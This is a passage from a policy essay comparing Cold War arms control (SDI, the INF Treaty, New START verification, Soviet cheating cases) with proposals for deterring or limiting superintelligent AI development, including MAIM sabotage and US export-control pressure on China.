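MAIM borrows the treaty's idea of mutual vulnerability, in that each government would leave its AI projects open to attack. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that governments that wanted such a system to work would build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. They would also stop short of the tightest computer security, so that rivals could see what they were doing. Sabotage might begin with cyberattacks on a training run, then escalate to covert damage to power lines, the killing of researchers and finally missile strikes.

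The parallel fails because different things are exposed. In Thomas Schelling's account of stability, cities were exposed but each side's weapons were safe. In MAIM, the exposed data centre is also the source of the dangerous capability, so it is more like a bomber on an open airfield than a city. MAIM depends on the temptation to strike first, which Schelling hoped to remove.

MAIM also requires a government to act in advance, on an estimate of what a rival's software will soon be able to do, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an attack that nobody could miss. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that such deterrence needs clear red lines that rivals can monitor. It also needs computer security strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for another government to get in, and that range is narrow and may not exist.

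Governments have often misjudged a rival's technical progress. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that Americans were surprised by the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957 and by the cheap, capable models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the risk of such misjudgement its main objection to MAIM, since a government may miss a threat until it is too late to act, or mistake an ordinary product for a threat and attack it.

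MAIM's defenders have some good replies. Delaney notes that vague red lines can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and it would probably send more if it were sure they would not be shot down. A government could also start with a small cyberattack, which would show where its limits were and leave time to negotiate. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that superintelligence creates reasons for conflict whether or not anyone writes down a doctrine, and that it is better to manage them through an orderly system. Even *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which expects any such system to be temporary because hardware and algorithms keep improving, accepts that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation.

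Delaney tries to estimate this probability, with China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 per cent. This result is very sensitive to judgements that nobody can check. Three estimates of 80 per cent would give 51 per cent, and three of 50 per cent would give about 13. But the calculation suggests that a person can find each step plausible and still doubt that all three would happen.

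Researchers at RAND have called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and some prefer a different lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the US AI industry more resilient, so that it can absorb an attack or a rival's breakthrough without panic. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both are closer to Schelling's advice about safe forces than MAIM is. If the argument for MAIM is right, though, resilience has a drawback, because a rival cannot stop a data centre that can survive sabotage.

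Chinese and Russian specialists seem to have published very little about MAIM, at least in English, which is a problem because their governments are supposed to make the threats. *Against racing to AGI* points out that MAIM works only if the important people already believe in it. Delaney reports that influential Chinese are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, and a government that shares those doubts would see no reason to sabotage a rival's AI project. In public, Chinese experts prefer to speak of partnership. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) calls on the two countries to work together as the major AI powers. Governments don't advertise their plans for cyberattacks, so China and Russia could be preparing in secret, but those preparations won't deter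 anyone until the other side finds out about them.

Russia has the simplest motive for sabotage. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proponents, says Putin "has little chance of obtaining the technology first", so Russia would lose little by stopping the race. Even if the United States and China agreed to advance slowly together, Russia might still sabotage them because it would gain nothing from their agreement. Russian strategists would also probably reject MAIM's assumption that governments can keep a contest over data centres separate from the nuclear balance. If an American cyberattack on a Russian data centre also disrupted a missile-warning network, they would count it as part of the same contest as warheads and interceptors.

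## The Strategic Defense Initiative, the INF Treaty and the Soviet collapse

Ronald Reagan's effort in the 1980s to build the kind of national missile defence that the ABM Treaty banned was the hardest test of Moscow's demand that limits on offence depend on limits on defence. Within nine years the two governments had abolished a class of missiles and the Soviet Union had broken up. Strategists in Washington, Moscow and Beijing still disagree about how American pressure, Soviet concessions and the collapse were connected. Their disagreement matters for AI because McGuire's plan for China assumes that a rival that falls far enough behind will accept limits.

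### From Star Wars to the INF Treaty

Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars, on 23 March 1983. It was a research programme on ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, including lasers and interceptors in orbit. Soviet leaders saw SDI, like any national missile defence, as an attempt to make an American first strike safe. American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, quotes a US intelligence estimate from the time that Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack but would value them against the weaker retaliation that would follow a Soviet first strike.

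The two governments were also quarrelling over missiles in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, which could reach Western Europe but not the United States. NATO responded in 1979 by deciding to station American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. In 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would deploy none of these missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Moscow refused. When the first American Pershing II and cruise missiles arrived in November 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in Geneva and did not agree to return until a year later.

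Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. He thought the arms race was dangerous, and ruinous for the Soviet economy, and in January 1986 he proposed to abolish all nuclear weapons in three stages. He and Reagan came close to agreeing on abolition at Reykjavik that October, but Gorbachev wanted SDI research kept in the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan insisted on wider testing. Yonas (2016), the programme's first chief scientist, quotes Gorbachev's ultimatum as "It's laboratory or goodbye." In *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian), issued after the summit, Reagan complained that Moscow had tied every subject into one package meant to kill SDI.

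Gorbachev untied the package four months later, more because of American politics than American technology. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) summarises a memorandum that his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote him on 25 February 1987. Yakovlev argued that the right wing was strong in Washington and that the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, had weakened Reagan, so Gorbachev needed to make a bold offer soon if he wanted any treaty with him. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would damage its reputation in Europe unless it had better news to announce.

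The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, met the next day. According to the record in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, the veteran diplomat Andrei Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted it would be "a step backwards". Gorbachev announced the decision on 28 February. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December. It provided for far more intrusive inspections than any earlier agreement.

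The ban on ground-launched missiles applied whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It did not cover missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, where the United States was ahead. The National Security Archive gives the numbers destroyed, and Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, the numbers of similar nuclear weapons that each side still had in other places:

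| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles destroyed | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range missiles destroyed | 957 | 169 |
| Total destroyed | 1,846 | 846 |
| Nuclear cruise missiles on heavy bombers, January 1991 | 800 | 1,700 |
| Nuclear cruise missiles at sea, January 1991 | 146 | 350 |

Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. Much of the gap came from Soviet spares, which the military meant to deploy only just before or during a war. Chekov counts 667 deployed Soviet missiles and 442 deployed American ones, a ratio of about three to two. But each SS-20 carried three warheads and each American missile only one, so the exchange was more lopsided in warheads than in deployed missiles.

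### The Oka missile

Russian officers resented losing the Oka, which NATO called the SS-23, more than any other missile. It was new, mobile and hard to find, and its tested range was 400 kilometres, 100 short of the treaty's lower limit. The American secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted it included anyway. In Moscow in April 1987 he told Gorbachev that if the treaty did not cover the Oka, the United States would have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Gorbachev gave way, and the Soviet Union eventually destroyed 239 Okas.

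Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes how Gorbachev gave up the Oka missile over the objections of Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff and usually his main ally in the army. Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, discussed the Oka with Shultz before Akhromeyev joined the meeting, and had moved on to other weapons by the time he arrived. The next day's newspapers gave the impression that the marshal had been there throughout. Shevardnadze repeated this in his memoirs and told his critics to ask Akhromeyev why the missile had been given up, but the transcripts support Akhromeyev by showing that he was absent when the Oka was discussed.

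The defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the concession a "state crime". He lost his job at the end of May, after a young West German landed a small aircraft beside Red Square and gave Gorbachev an excuse to dismiss senior officers. Party officials threatened to discipline other officers who kept raising the subject.

By Chekov's account, the Americans had an argument too, because upgrades could have increased the Oka's range and their negotiators believed it already exceeded 500 kilometres. Some Russian experts have since described the concession as a trade in which Washington gave up plans for a new short-range missile in Europe to succeed the Lance, but Chekov disagrees. When Gorbachev complained in May 1989 that the Americans were still developing that missile, an American diplomat replied that it had never been part of the bargain. NATO postponed the missile that month, mainly because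 Gorbachev had announced large cuts in Soviet forces, and Washington cancelled it a year later, after the Berlin Wall had fallen. Chekov concludes that events in Europe would probably have stopped the American missile even if the Soviet Union had kept the Oka.

The INF Treaty lasted until 2 August 2019. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of developing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019. He also objected that the treaty left China free to build such missiles. By then, Chekov writes, China had made ground-launched regional missiles the backbone of its arsenal. Hiim and Trøan report that Chinese officials called the charge of Russian cheating a pretext and said Washington wanted to be free to deploy missiles in Europe and Asia. Russian cheating and American interest in new missiles could both be true, and Beijing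 had reason to regret the end of a treaty that restrained the other two powers but not China.

### Pressure, dialogue or surrender

Americans who credit pressure can point to the Pershing missiles, which George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, said in June 1988 had "forced the Soviets to the bargaining table". The historian John Maurer generalizes this view in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Towards More Competitive Long-Term Arms Control*. He expects rival great powers to use negotiations to dismantle the weapons that threaten them most, while preserving the fields where they think they have an advantage. The INF Treaty fits this description well. The United States gave up missiles it had deployed partly to trade them, got rid of the Soviet SS-20, and kept its larger stock of cruise missiles on ships and bombers.

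Marshall Billingslea's boast about spending a rival "into oblivion" belongs to the same tradition. He made it in May 2020, a month after Trump made him arms control envoy, in Morrison's interview *Special Presidential Envoy Marshall Billingslea on the Future of Nuclear Arms Control* (2020). Billingslea, who had spent the previous three years applying financial pressure at the Treasury, called winning arms races a "tried-and-true practice". He added that "we sure would like to avoid it", which most retellings leave out, and said his proposed treaty with Russia and China was meant to prevent a race. But he also said he was less interested in what China wanted than in what it needed to do, and he did not foresee any limits on American missile defence. China never joined the talks on the treaty.

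Other Americans give more credit to the people involved and their meetings. An account in War on the Rocks attributes the INF Treaty to Reagan's ambition, the bureaucratic skill of his negotiator Paul Nitze, and Gorbachev's hope of eliminating nuclear weapons. In Savranskaya and Blanton's account, Gorbachev learned at the summits that Reagan also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and answered to voters as well as arms manufacturers. Margaret Thatcher explained to him in March 1987 why the Soviet army frightened Western Europeans, and he kept repeating her explanation to the Politburo.

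Many Russian writers describe the same events as surrender. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert who worked on these negotiations, called his 2007 memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*. Gorbachev's defenders reply that he gave up missiles that could not reach America in exchange for the removal of American missiles that could strike the Soviet Union within minutes. He also hoped to follow the INF Treaty with a treaty halving long-range weapons before Reagan left office. That treaty, START I, was not signed until July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union ceased to exist, which makes it easy for Russian critics to argue that he made concessions before securing what he wanted in return.

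Those who describe Gorbachev's arms control as a surrender leave out how much of his disarmament programme came from the Soviet army. Akhromeyev's staff had secretly drafted the January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons before Gorbachev knew of it. Soviet military studies in 1968 and 1972 had found that troops expected to advance 150 kilometres a day would cover less than 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of them would die of radiation. Removing nuclear weapons from Europe would have left the Soviet side with its advantage in conventional forces. Akhromeyev quarrelled with Gorbachev over the Oka missile and later concessions, not over the abolition plan, a distinction that angry generals tend to blur in their memoirs.

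### What SDI did to Soviet policy and spending

In the pressure account, SDI is usually the decisive factor. In the popular version, Reagan challenged the Soviet Union to a technological race it could not afford, and Gorbachev gave up. Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces who works in Geneva, tested this against the papers of Vitaly Kataev, a senior official in the Communist Party's defence industry department from 1974 to 1990.

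The dates don't fit the story well. Soviet officials decided to return to the Geneva talks in the autumn of 1984, but the papers show no sign that they considered SDI's specific effects until about 1985. The officials also did not soften their positions on missiles when they returned. They wanted limits on missile defence in general, as they had since the ABM Treaty, and were prepared to postpone cuts in their arsenal until they got those limits. SDI therefore seems to have delayed agreement.

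Moscow's first large response to SDI was to compete. Soviet weapons designers were delighted with Reagan's programme because it let them demand one of their own. In July 1985 the leadership approved two huge research plans, one mainly for ground-based missile defences and the other for weapons in space. The plans included a laser battle station called Skif, which engineers had been working on since 1976. After Reykjavik, Gorbachev's government worried that testing Skif would undermine its case against weapons in orbit, and cancelled most of the experiments. A mock-up of the station launched in May 1987 failed to reach orbit because of a software error. Work on the project stopped within months.

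The second response was much cheaper. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet planners then worked out how to defeat a shield if one were ever built. Missiles could burn their fuel faster and spin to spread the heat of a laser, warheads could fly among decoys, and simple rockets could destroy the satellites the defence relied on. The Soviets estimated that the programme for attacking satellites would cost about 5 per cent as much as the plan for ground-based defences and less than 1 per cent as much as the plan for space.

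Podvig argues that these countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate. Formal approval came only in August 1987, six months after Gorbachev separated the INF talks from the dispute over SDI, so the approval alone cannot explain that decision. But a planning paper from January 1987 already set out the main options, and Savranskaya and Blanton agree that the leadership's fear of SDI had faded by early 1987.

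Podvig also finds it unlikely that the response to SDI put any measurable strain on the Soviet economy. Most of the projects in the 1985 plans were older than SDI, many never got past the planning stage, and those that did were among the cheapest. The papers are limited because they come from one official, and the General Staff's archives remain closed. Podvig also warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he relied instead on which weapons the factories built and tested. On that evidence, the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union is probably wrong.

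A broader version of the pressure account still holds. Forty years of military competition had heavily burdened the Soviet economy, and Gorbachev wanted relief. His aide Anatoly Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that the country could not revive without shedding the cost of the arms race. But in the same entry he also wrote that Gorbachev was willing to take risks because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". Gorbachev made his largest concessions as he was becoming less afraid of the United States.

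The Pershing missiles are better evidence than SDI that pressure worked. Gorbachev called them a gun to his country's temple, and the wish to remove them was a real motive for the treaty. But in 1983 Soviet leaders had reacted to them by leaving the talks, moving more missiles into East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and improving the radars and command systems around Moscow. They also believed that the Pershing II could fly 2,500 kilometres. Its range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet diplomats did not believe the Americans who told them this. The missiles gave Washington something valuable to trade, but no trade was possible until the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted one.

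SDI also had an unwelcome legacy for the United States. In 1987 a Soviet design bureau expanded the countermeasures to include a warhead that would glide through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences. Engineers tested it in 1990, and Russia revived it in 2004 in response to a later American missile defence system. It became the Avangard, one of the new weapons that Vladimir Putin presented in 2018.

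### The Soviet lesson in Chinese texts

McGuire writes that leading strategists of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Chinese armed forces, think arms control concessions weakened the Soviet Union's strategic position and contributed to its decline. He does not name the strategists. His sentence also uses the word "struggle", which appears in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, so the textbook may be his source for both points. An American summary is a poor guide to how these officers argue or how many of them agree.

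Xi Jinping blamed the Soviet collapse on a struggle over ideology in a January 2013 speech to senior party members, which the party journal *Qiushi* published in 2019. He said Soviet leaders had allowed people to repudiate Lenin, Stalin and the party's history, until party organisations hardly functioned and the army was no longer under the party's leadership. Xi did not mention arms treaties in that passage. But a leader who believes this has good reason to avoid looking like Gorbachev, who hid a concession from his chief of staff and then punished officers for complaining.

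Wu, a civilian, draws a more balanced lesson from the Soviet case. He warns that a country can harm its security by conceding too much for an agreement, and that it can also harm itself by building too many weapons, because the cost strains its economy and its neighbours respond. A Chinese official could take both warnings from the Soviet Union. Wu lists Gorbachev's concessions on the INF Treaty without calling any of them a surrender, and cites NATO's combination of deploying missiles and negotiating as a case in which arms control improved security.

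The military argument also doesn't fully fit the facts. In 1989 the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell, and in December 1991, after a failed coup by hardliners in August, the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states. It still had more than 10,000 long-range nuclear warheads at the time. No foreign army had exploited the loss of the missiles it gave up, and the Oka would not have helped it keep Lithuania and Ukraine in the union. Treaties may have lost Gorbachev support among his officers, some of whom backed the coup, but economic failure, nationalism and his own political reforms explain much more of the collapse.

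China had also asked for one of the Soviet concessions, giving up the missiles in Asia that could reach Chinese cities. Moscow at first meant to keep some of them. Beijing pressed both superpowers to make the treaty cover the whole world, and linked the missiles to better relations with Moscow. It also opposed including British and French weapons, because it feared that its own would be next. It got what it wanted on both points. The treaty therefore made China safer, even if a PLA strategist regards it as a Soviet mistake.

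### Maximum pressure and Chinese AI

McGuire proposes "maximum pressure", a plan to widen the American lead before negotiating. Washington would close every gap in its export controls while keeping open a narrow dialogue on safety. He also considers the opposite course, loosening the controls and letting China catch up, but thinks it would make American security depend on Chinese goodwill.

McGuire's plan works only if tighter controls widen the American lead as much as he expects, and if the gap frightens Beijing into accepting limits on its own AI in exchange for modest limits on the United States. Beijing must then keep its word, which McGuire expects because superior American models would help detect and punish cheating.

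McGuire also says that AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, an eight-month lead makes American models about four times as capable as Chinese ones, and a twenty-four-month lead makes them sixty-four times as capable. That gap might well frighten Beijing, but even with a twenty-four-month lead, China would have models as capable as the Americans' original ones twenty-four months after talks began. Six years passed between Reagan's zero option and the INF Treaty. A negotiation that long would leave China with every capability that had alarmed the Americans at the outset, unless the controls stopped Chinese progress altogether.

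The Soviet record supports some of McGuire's premises better than others. It suggests that a government under pressure need not yield and may first try to compete. Moscow answered the Pershings with more missiles and SDI with a programme of its own. China already has cheap responses to the American lead in AI. Besides smuggling and renting chips, its companies use "distillation", training a model on the answers of a stronger one. McGuire wants the loopholes closed, but these methods resemble the countermeasures that let Soviet planners stop worrying about SDI.

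Frontier AI already works, unlike SDI's beam weapons, and this greatly strengthens McGuire's argument. Velikhov could tell Soviet leaders, correctly, that beam weapons would not work for many years. No Chinese scientist could honestly tell Xi the same about frontier AI, which already writes software and finds weaknesses in computer networks. Countermeasures such as decoys can defeat a missile shield, but they can't give a country the economic and military benefits of a better model. China therefore has more reason to take the American lead seriously than the Soviet Union had with SDI, though this also gives China a reason to make almost any sacrifice to catch up.

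McGuire hardly discusses the premise about Washington. His bargain requires the United States to accept limits, even modest ones, when it is further ahead than ever. Reagan did something like this when he traded away the Pershings, which he had deployed to match the SS-20. He overruled his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads. But Reagan thought SDI would change everything, and he refused to confine it to the laboratory even when Gorbachev offered to halve the Soviet long-range arsenal. American officials talk about AI much more as Reagan talked about SDI than as he talked about the Pershings.

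McGuire could reply that his plan does not depend on Chinese goodwill or consent. Washington gets an agreement it can enforce if Beijing yields, and if Beijing races instead, it does so from further behind while the United States is better protected against Chinese cyberattacks. He could add that few people in 1983 expected Moscow ever to accept the zero option, and that Soviet leaders repeatedly rejected it before they signed it. On this view, Chinese refusals in the first few years of a campaign would be weak evidence that China would never agree.

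A Chinese strategist might answer that if the plan benefits the United States with or without an agreement, Beijing has little reason to trust the agreement. Once China was weak enough to sign, Washington would have no need to keep its promises, and the strategist could cite the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002. He could add that McGuire warns that Chinese officers see Soviet concessions as a cause of Soviet decline, yet proposes to put China in the position the Soviet Union was in when it made those concessions. If the warning is accurate, the pressure would strengthen the officers who say that China must never negotiate while it is behind.

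A government that had drawn this lesson would probably race, at least while its leaders believed they could narrow the gap. Hiim and Trøan write that American pressure over nuclear talks may backfire because Chinese leaders find it politically difficult to give in. They suggest that Beijing would find it harder to refuse wider forums, such as talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, because China dislikes being isolated.

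Xi could probably impose a concession if he wanted one. He has dismissed many of his most senior generals, and no Chinese marshal could call his decisions a crime. But Gorbachev conceded as much as he did because he wanted resources for reform at home and had stopped believing that the United States would attack. McGuire's campaign would reduce China's resources for AI but raise its fear of American power, so it would reproduce at most the first of these motives.

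## Inspection and cheating: from Soviet weapons to limits on AI

McGuire expects superior American models to help catch Chinese cheating, but many other Americans doubt that anything could. To them, the main lesson of the Cold War treaties is that the Soviets cheated, whereas Chinese specialists tend to worry about what inspectors would learn while looking for violations.

### From satellites to inspectors

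In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. As Wu recounts, they thought a worldwide network of ground stations, ships and aircraft would probably detect explosions above one kiloton in the atmosphere and five kilotons underground. (A kiloton equals the blast of 1,000 tons of TNT.) Inspectors would have to visit the site of any ambiguous event. The governments then argued over how many visits to allow and who could veto one. The 1963 test ban avoided the problem by not covering underground tests.

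SALT I also had no inspectors. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them. Soviet negotiators refused to supply any figures on their own forces, so both delegations used American numbers and American code names for Soviet missiles. The Soviet armed forces also kept the figures from their own diplomats, who had to learn about Soviet weapons from the Americans. In a well-known story, an American general, Royal Allison, showed a map of Soviet missile sites, and General Nikolai Ogarkov took him aside and told him not to do it again because the civilians in the Soviet delegation had no clearance to see such things. Chinese diplomats who discuss military AI may know just as little about their own army's systems.

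A similar idea had failed in 1964, when the United States proposed a missile freeze with inspections that Moscow refused. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits the later success to better spy satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives more weight to changes in the rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft with the same boosters from similar pads, so a photograph could not show which was which. By about 1970 the missiles sat in silos and the space rockets had grown larger. Which explanation is right matters for AI, because building a better sensor is easier than making a rival's military and civilian computing look different.

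SALT II also restricted improvements to missiles, which photographs could not show. American analysts needed the radio signals a missile sends during a test flight, and the two governments agreed not to encrypt those signals where encryption would hinder verification. Under American pressure, Moscow also handed over a short table of its own forces.

The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were small and mobile and could move at night, so satellites were no longer enough to check compliance. Reagan's negotiators demanded the right to inspect almost any missile-related site at any time. American officials later decided that they could not accept this, because Soviet inspectors would have the same right and might see stealth technology. The treaty instead gave each side a permanent inspection post at the gate of one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made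 a permitted missile that resembled the banned SS-20. A sensor at the gate let the Americans tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's design.

START I and New START extended inspections to long-range weapons. Under New START, each side could make eighteen visits a year. The inspectors chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under covers, so the inspectors could count the warheads without seeing what they looked like. The governments also exchanged figures twice a year and notified each other when missiles moved.

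### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the secret biological weapons

Many Americans remember two other stories better. In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could help direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking satellites. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it violated the treaty. Soviet planners had wanted it for early warning and chose the inland site largely because building further north, on permafrost, would have cost more.

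The other case, the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, was far worse. The 1972 convention bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. Soon after signing it, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian organisation that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

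A satellite spotted the Soviet radar before it was finished, and Washington said it would sign no START treaty until Moscow agreed to tear it down. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for nearly two decades, and no satellite could have exposed it, because the equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines also grows anthrax. People often cite both cases as proof that treaties could not stop Soviet cheating, but that conclusion fits the biological programme better than the radar.

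Inspecting biological sites remained difficult even after the Cold War. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed on mutual visits. Russian experts toured plants of the drug company Pfizer in 1994, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits soon stopped. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect American companies' commercial secrets.

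### What ended with New START

In early 2021, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START for five years without conditions, though some American experts had wanted a shorter extension to keep pressure on Russia, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In early 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in all the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. Washington responded by withholding its own data.

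So when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, no inspector had visited a missile base under it for almost six years. The expiry ended the right to restart inspections and the legal limits on long-range weapons, which both governments had said they would keep observing. It also ended their promise not to hide those weapons from each other's satellites, which had become the main means of checking. The 1988 agreement on notifying each other of missile launches remains in force.

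The loss may be greater than it appears from the numbers. Wu argued in 2021 that well-designed openness improves security more than any particular cut in weapons. He cited seven former American nuclear commanders who supported New START in 2010 because its inspections would give a view of Russian forces that satellites could not.

### How much openness an agreement needs

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals arm when they should prefer a deal, since two rivals that both arm often end up poorer and about as strong relative to each other as before. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be the full answer, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

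In their model, one state could arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. Without a deal, the first state arms, and the second may respond with its own build-up, sanctions or war. Both states benefit from a deal that avoids this, and the first risks losing its share of the benefit if it cheats.

Suppose, using invented numbers and leaving out the model's discount for future gains, that a secret effort costs 1 and has a 20 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 30. The expected profit is 5. The deal is worth 10 to the state, which loses it if inspectors catch the effort or if the effort succeeds, since everyone then finds out. To cancel the profit of 5, the chance of losing the deal must be 50 per cent. Success accounts for 20 percentage points of that, so inspectors must add the other 30 by catching about 38 per cent of the efforts that have not yet succeeded. If the weapon becomes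 easier to build and the chance of success rises to 30 per cent, the expected profit rises to 8 and inspectors must catch about 71 per cent of them.

But inspectors who see more also learn more about where to strike. Suppose that inspectors who can catch more than 60 per cent of secret efforts also learn so much about the first state's bases that their own government would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. Any detection rate between 38 and 60 per cent would then work in the easier case, but no rate would work in the harder one, because the deal requires a rate of at least 71 per cent and the first state can safely allow only 60.

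The temptation to cheat therefore never rules out a deal by itself. If inspection had no side effects, the two states could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. The obstacle is that the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq still had something to hide. Inspections can also expose weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed them because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down.

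The INF case fits the model less well. The inspections proposed in 1987 were less intrusive than those of 1983, but the Politburo had also decided that generals who opposed them were covering up waste and incompetence more than protecting Soviet power. The perceived danger of an inspection therefore depends partly on who is in charge. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that changes of leadership and unrest at home can make arms control possible. In her account, rivals that expect deceit may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive checks, while those that used to rely on informal understandings choose a lightly monitored one.

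### When civilian and military uses look alike

Vaynman and Volpe ask why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others. They examine twenty-four technologies, from early firearms to drones, and classify each by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones and by how widely armies and economies use it. A widely used technology is harder to inspect safely because inspectors could also see other secrets.

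| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since about 1970: satellites could suffice | Warships and tanks: no inspections, or restricted ones |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, and satellites since about 1970: almost no agreements |

They call the last group the "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that attack satellites. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Washington refused, and also feared that inspections would expose the satellites its forces and companies relied on. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and it has no inspections.

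Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and they recommend rules on what states do with it rather than on what they own. Their forecast concerns military AI systems whose purpose is hidden in their code. A limit on training frontier models would apply to chips and large data centres, which are more visible. But the same data centre can train a model one month and serve customers or an army the next, so an inspector allowed inside would still have trouble telling what it was being used for.

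### Wu's argument for more openness without inspectors

Chinese specialists have long argued that openness favours the stronger side, because a small force survives by hiding. START I, for example, required the Soviet Union to bring mobile launchers at a chosen base into the open within twelve hours of an American request, up to seven times a year, so that satellites could count them. Moscow could accept this because, unlike China, it had many other missiles in silos and submarines.

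Wu accepts this argument about inspections but rejects the wider habit of secrecy. He wants China to publish the approximate number of its warheads, the names of all its nuclear missiles and most of its test launches, but keep technical details and operating procedures secret. Secrecy, he writes, damages China's image, arouses needless suspicion and even weakens deterrence to some extent. He bases this on the American-Soviet record, in which each side tended to assume the worst when it knew little. But he says inspections of the American-Russian kind would undermine China's deterrent, which depends on concealment and movement. These positions are consistent, because an enemy who knows how many missiles China has must still find them.

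Zhao (2020) gave similar advice in *Practical Ways to Promote U.S.-China Arms Control Cooperation*. He thought China's missiles had become varied and mobile enough for Beijing to reveal more about their total number. He reported that many Chinese experts suspect that verification helps spies and doubt that it can catch cheating by a more technologically advanced country. They therefore fear that the United States could cheat, whereas Americans expect China to cheat because its courts and press are not free.

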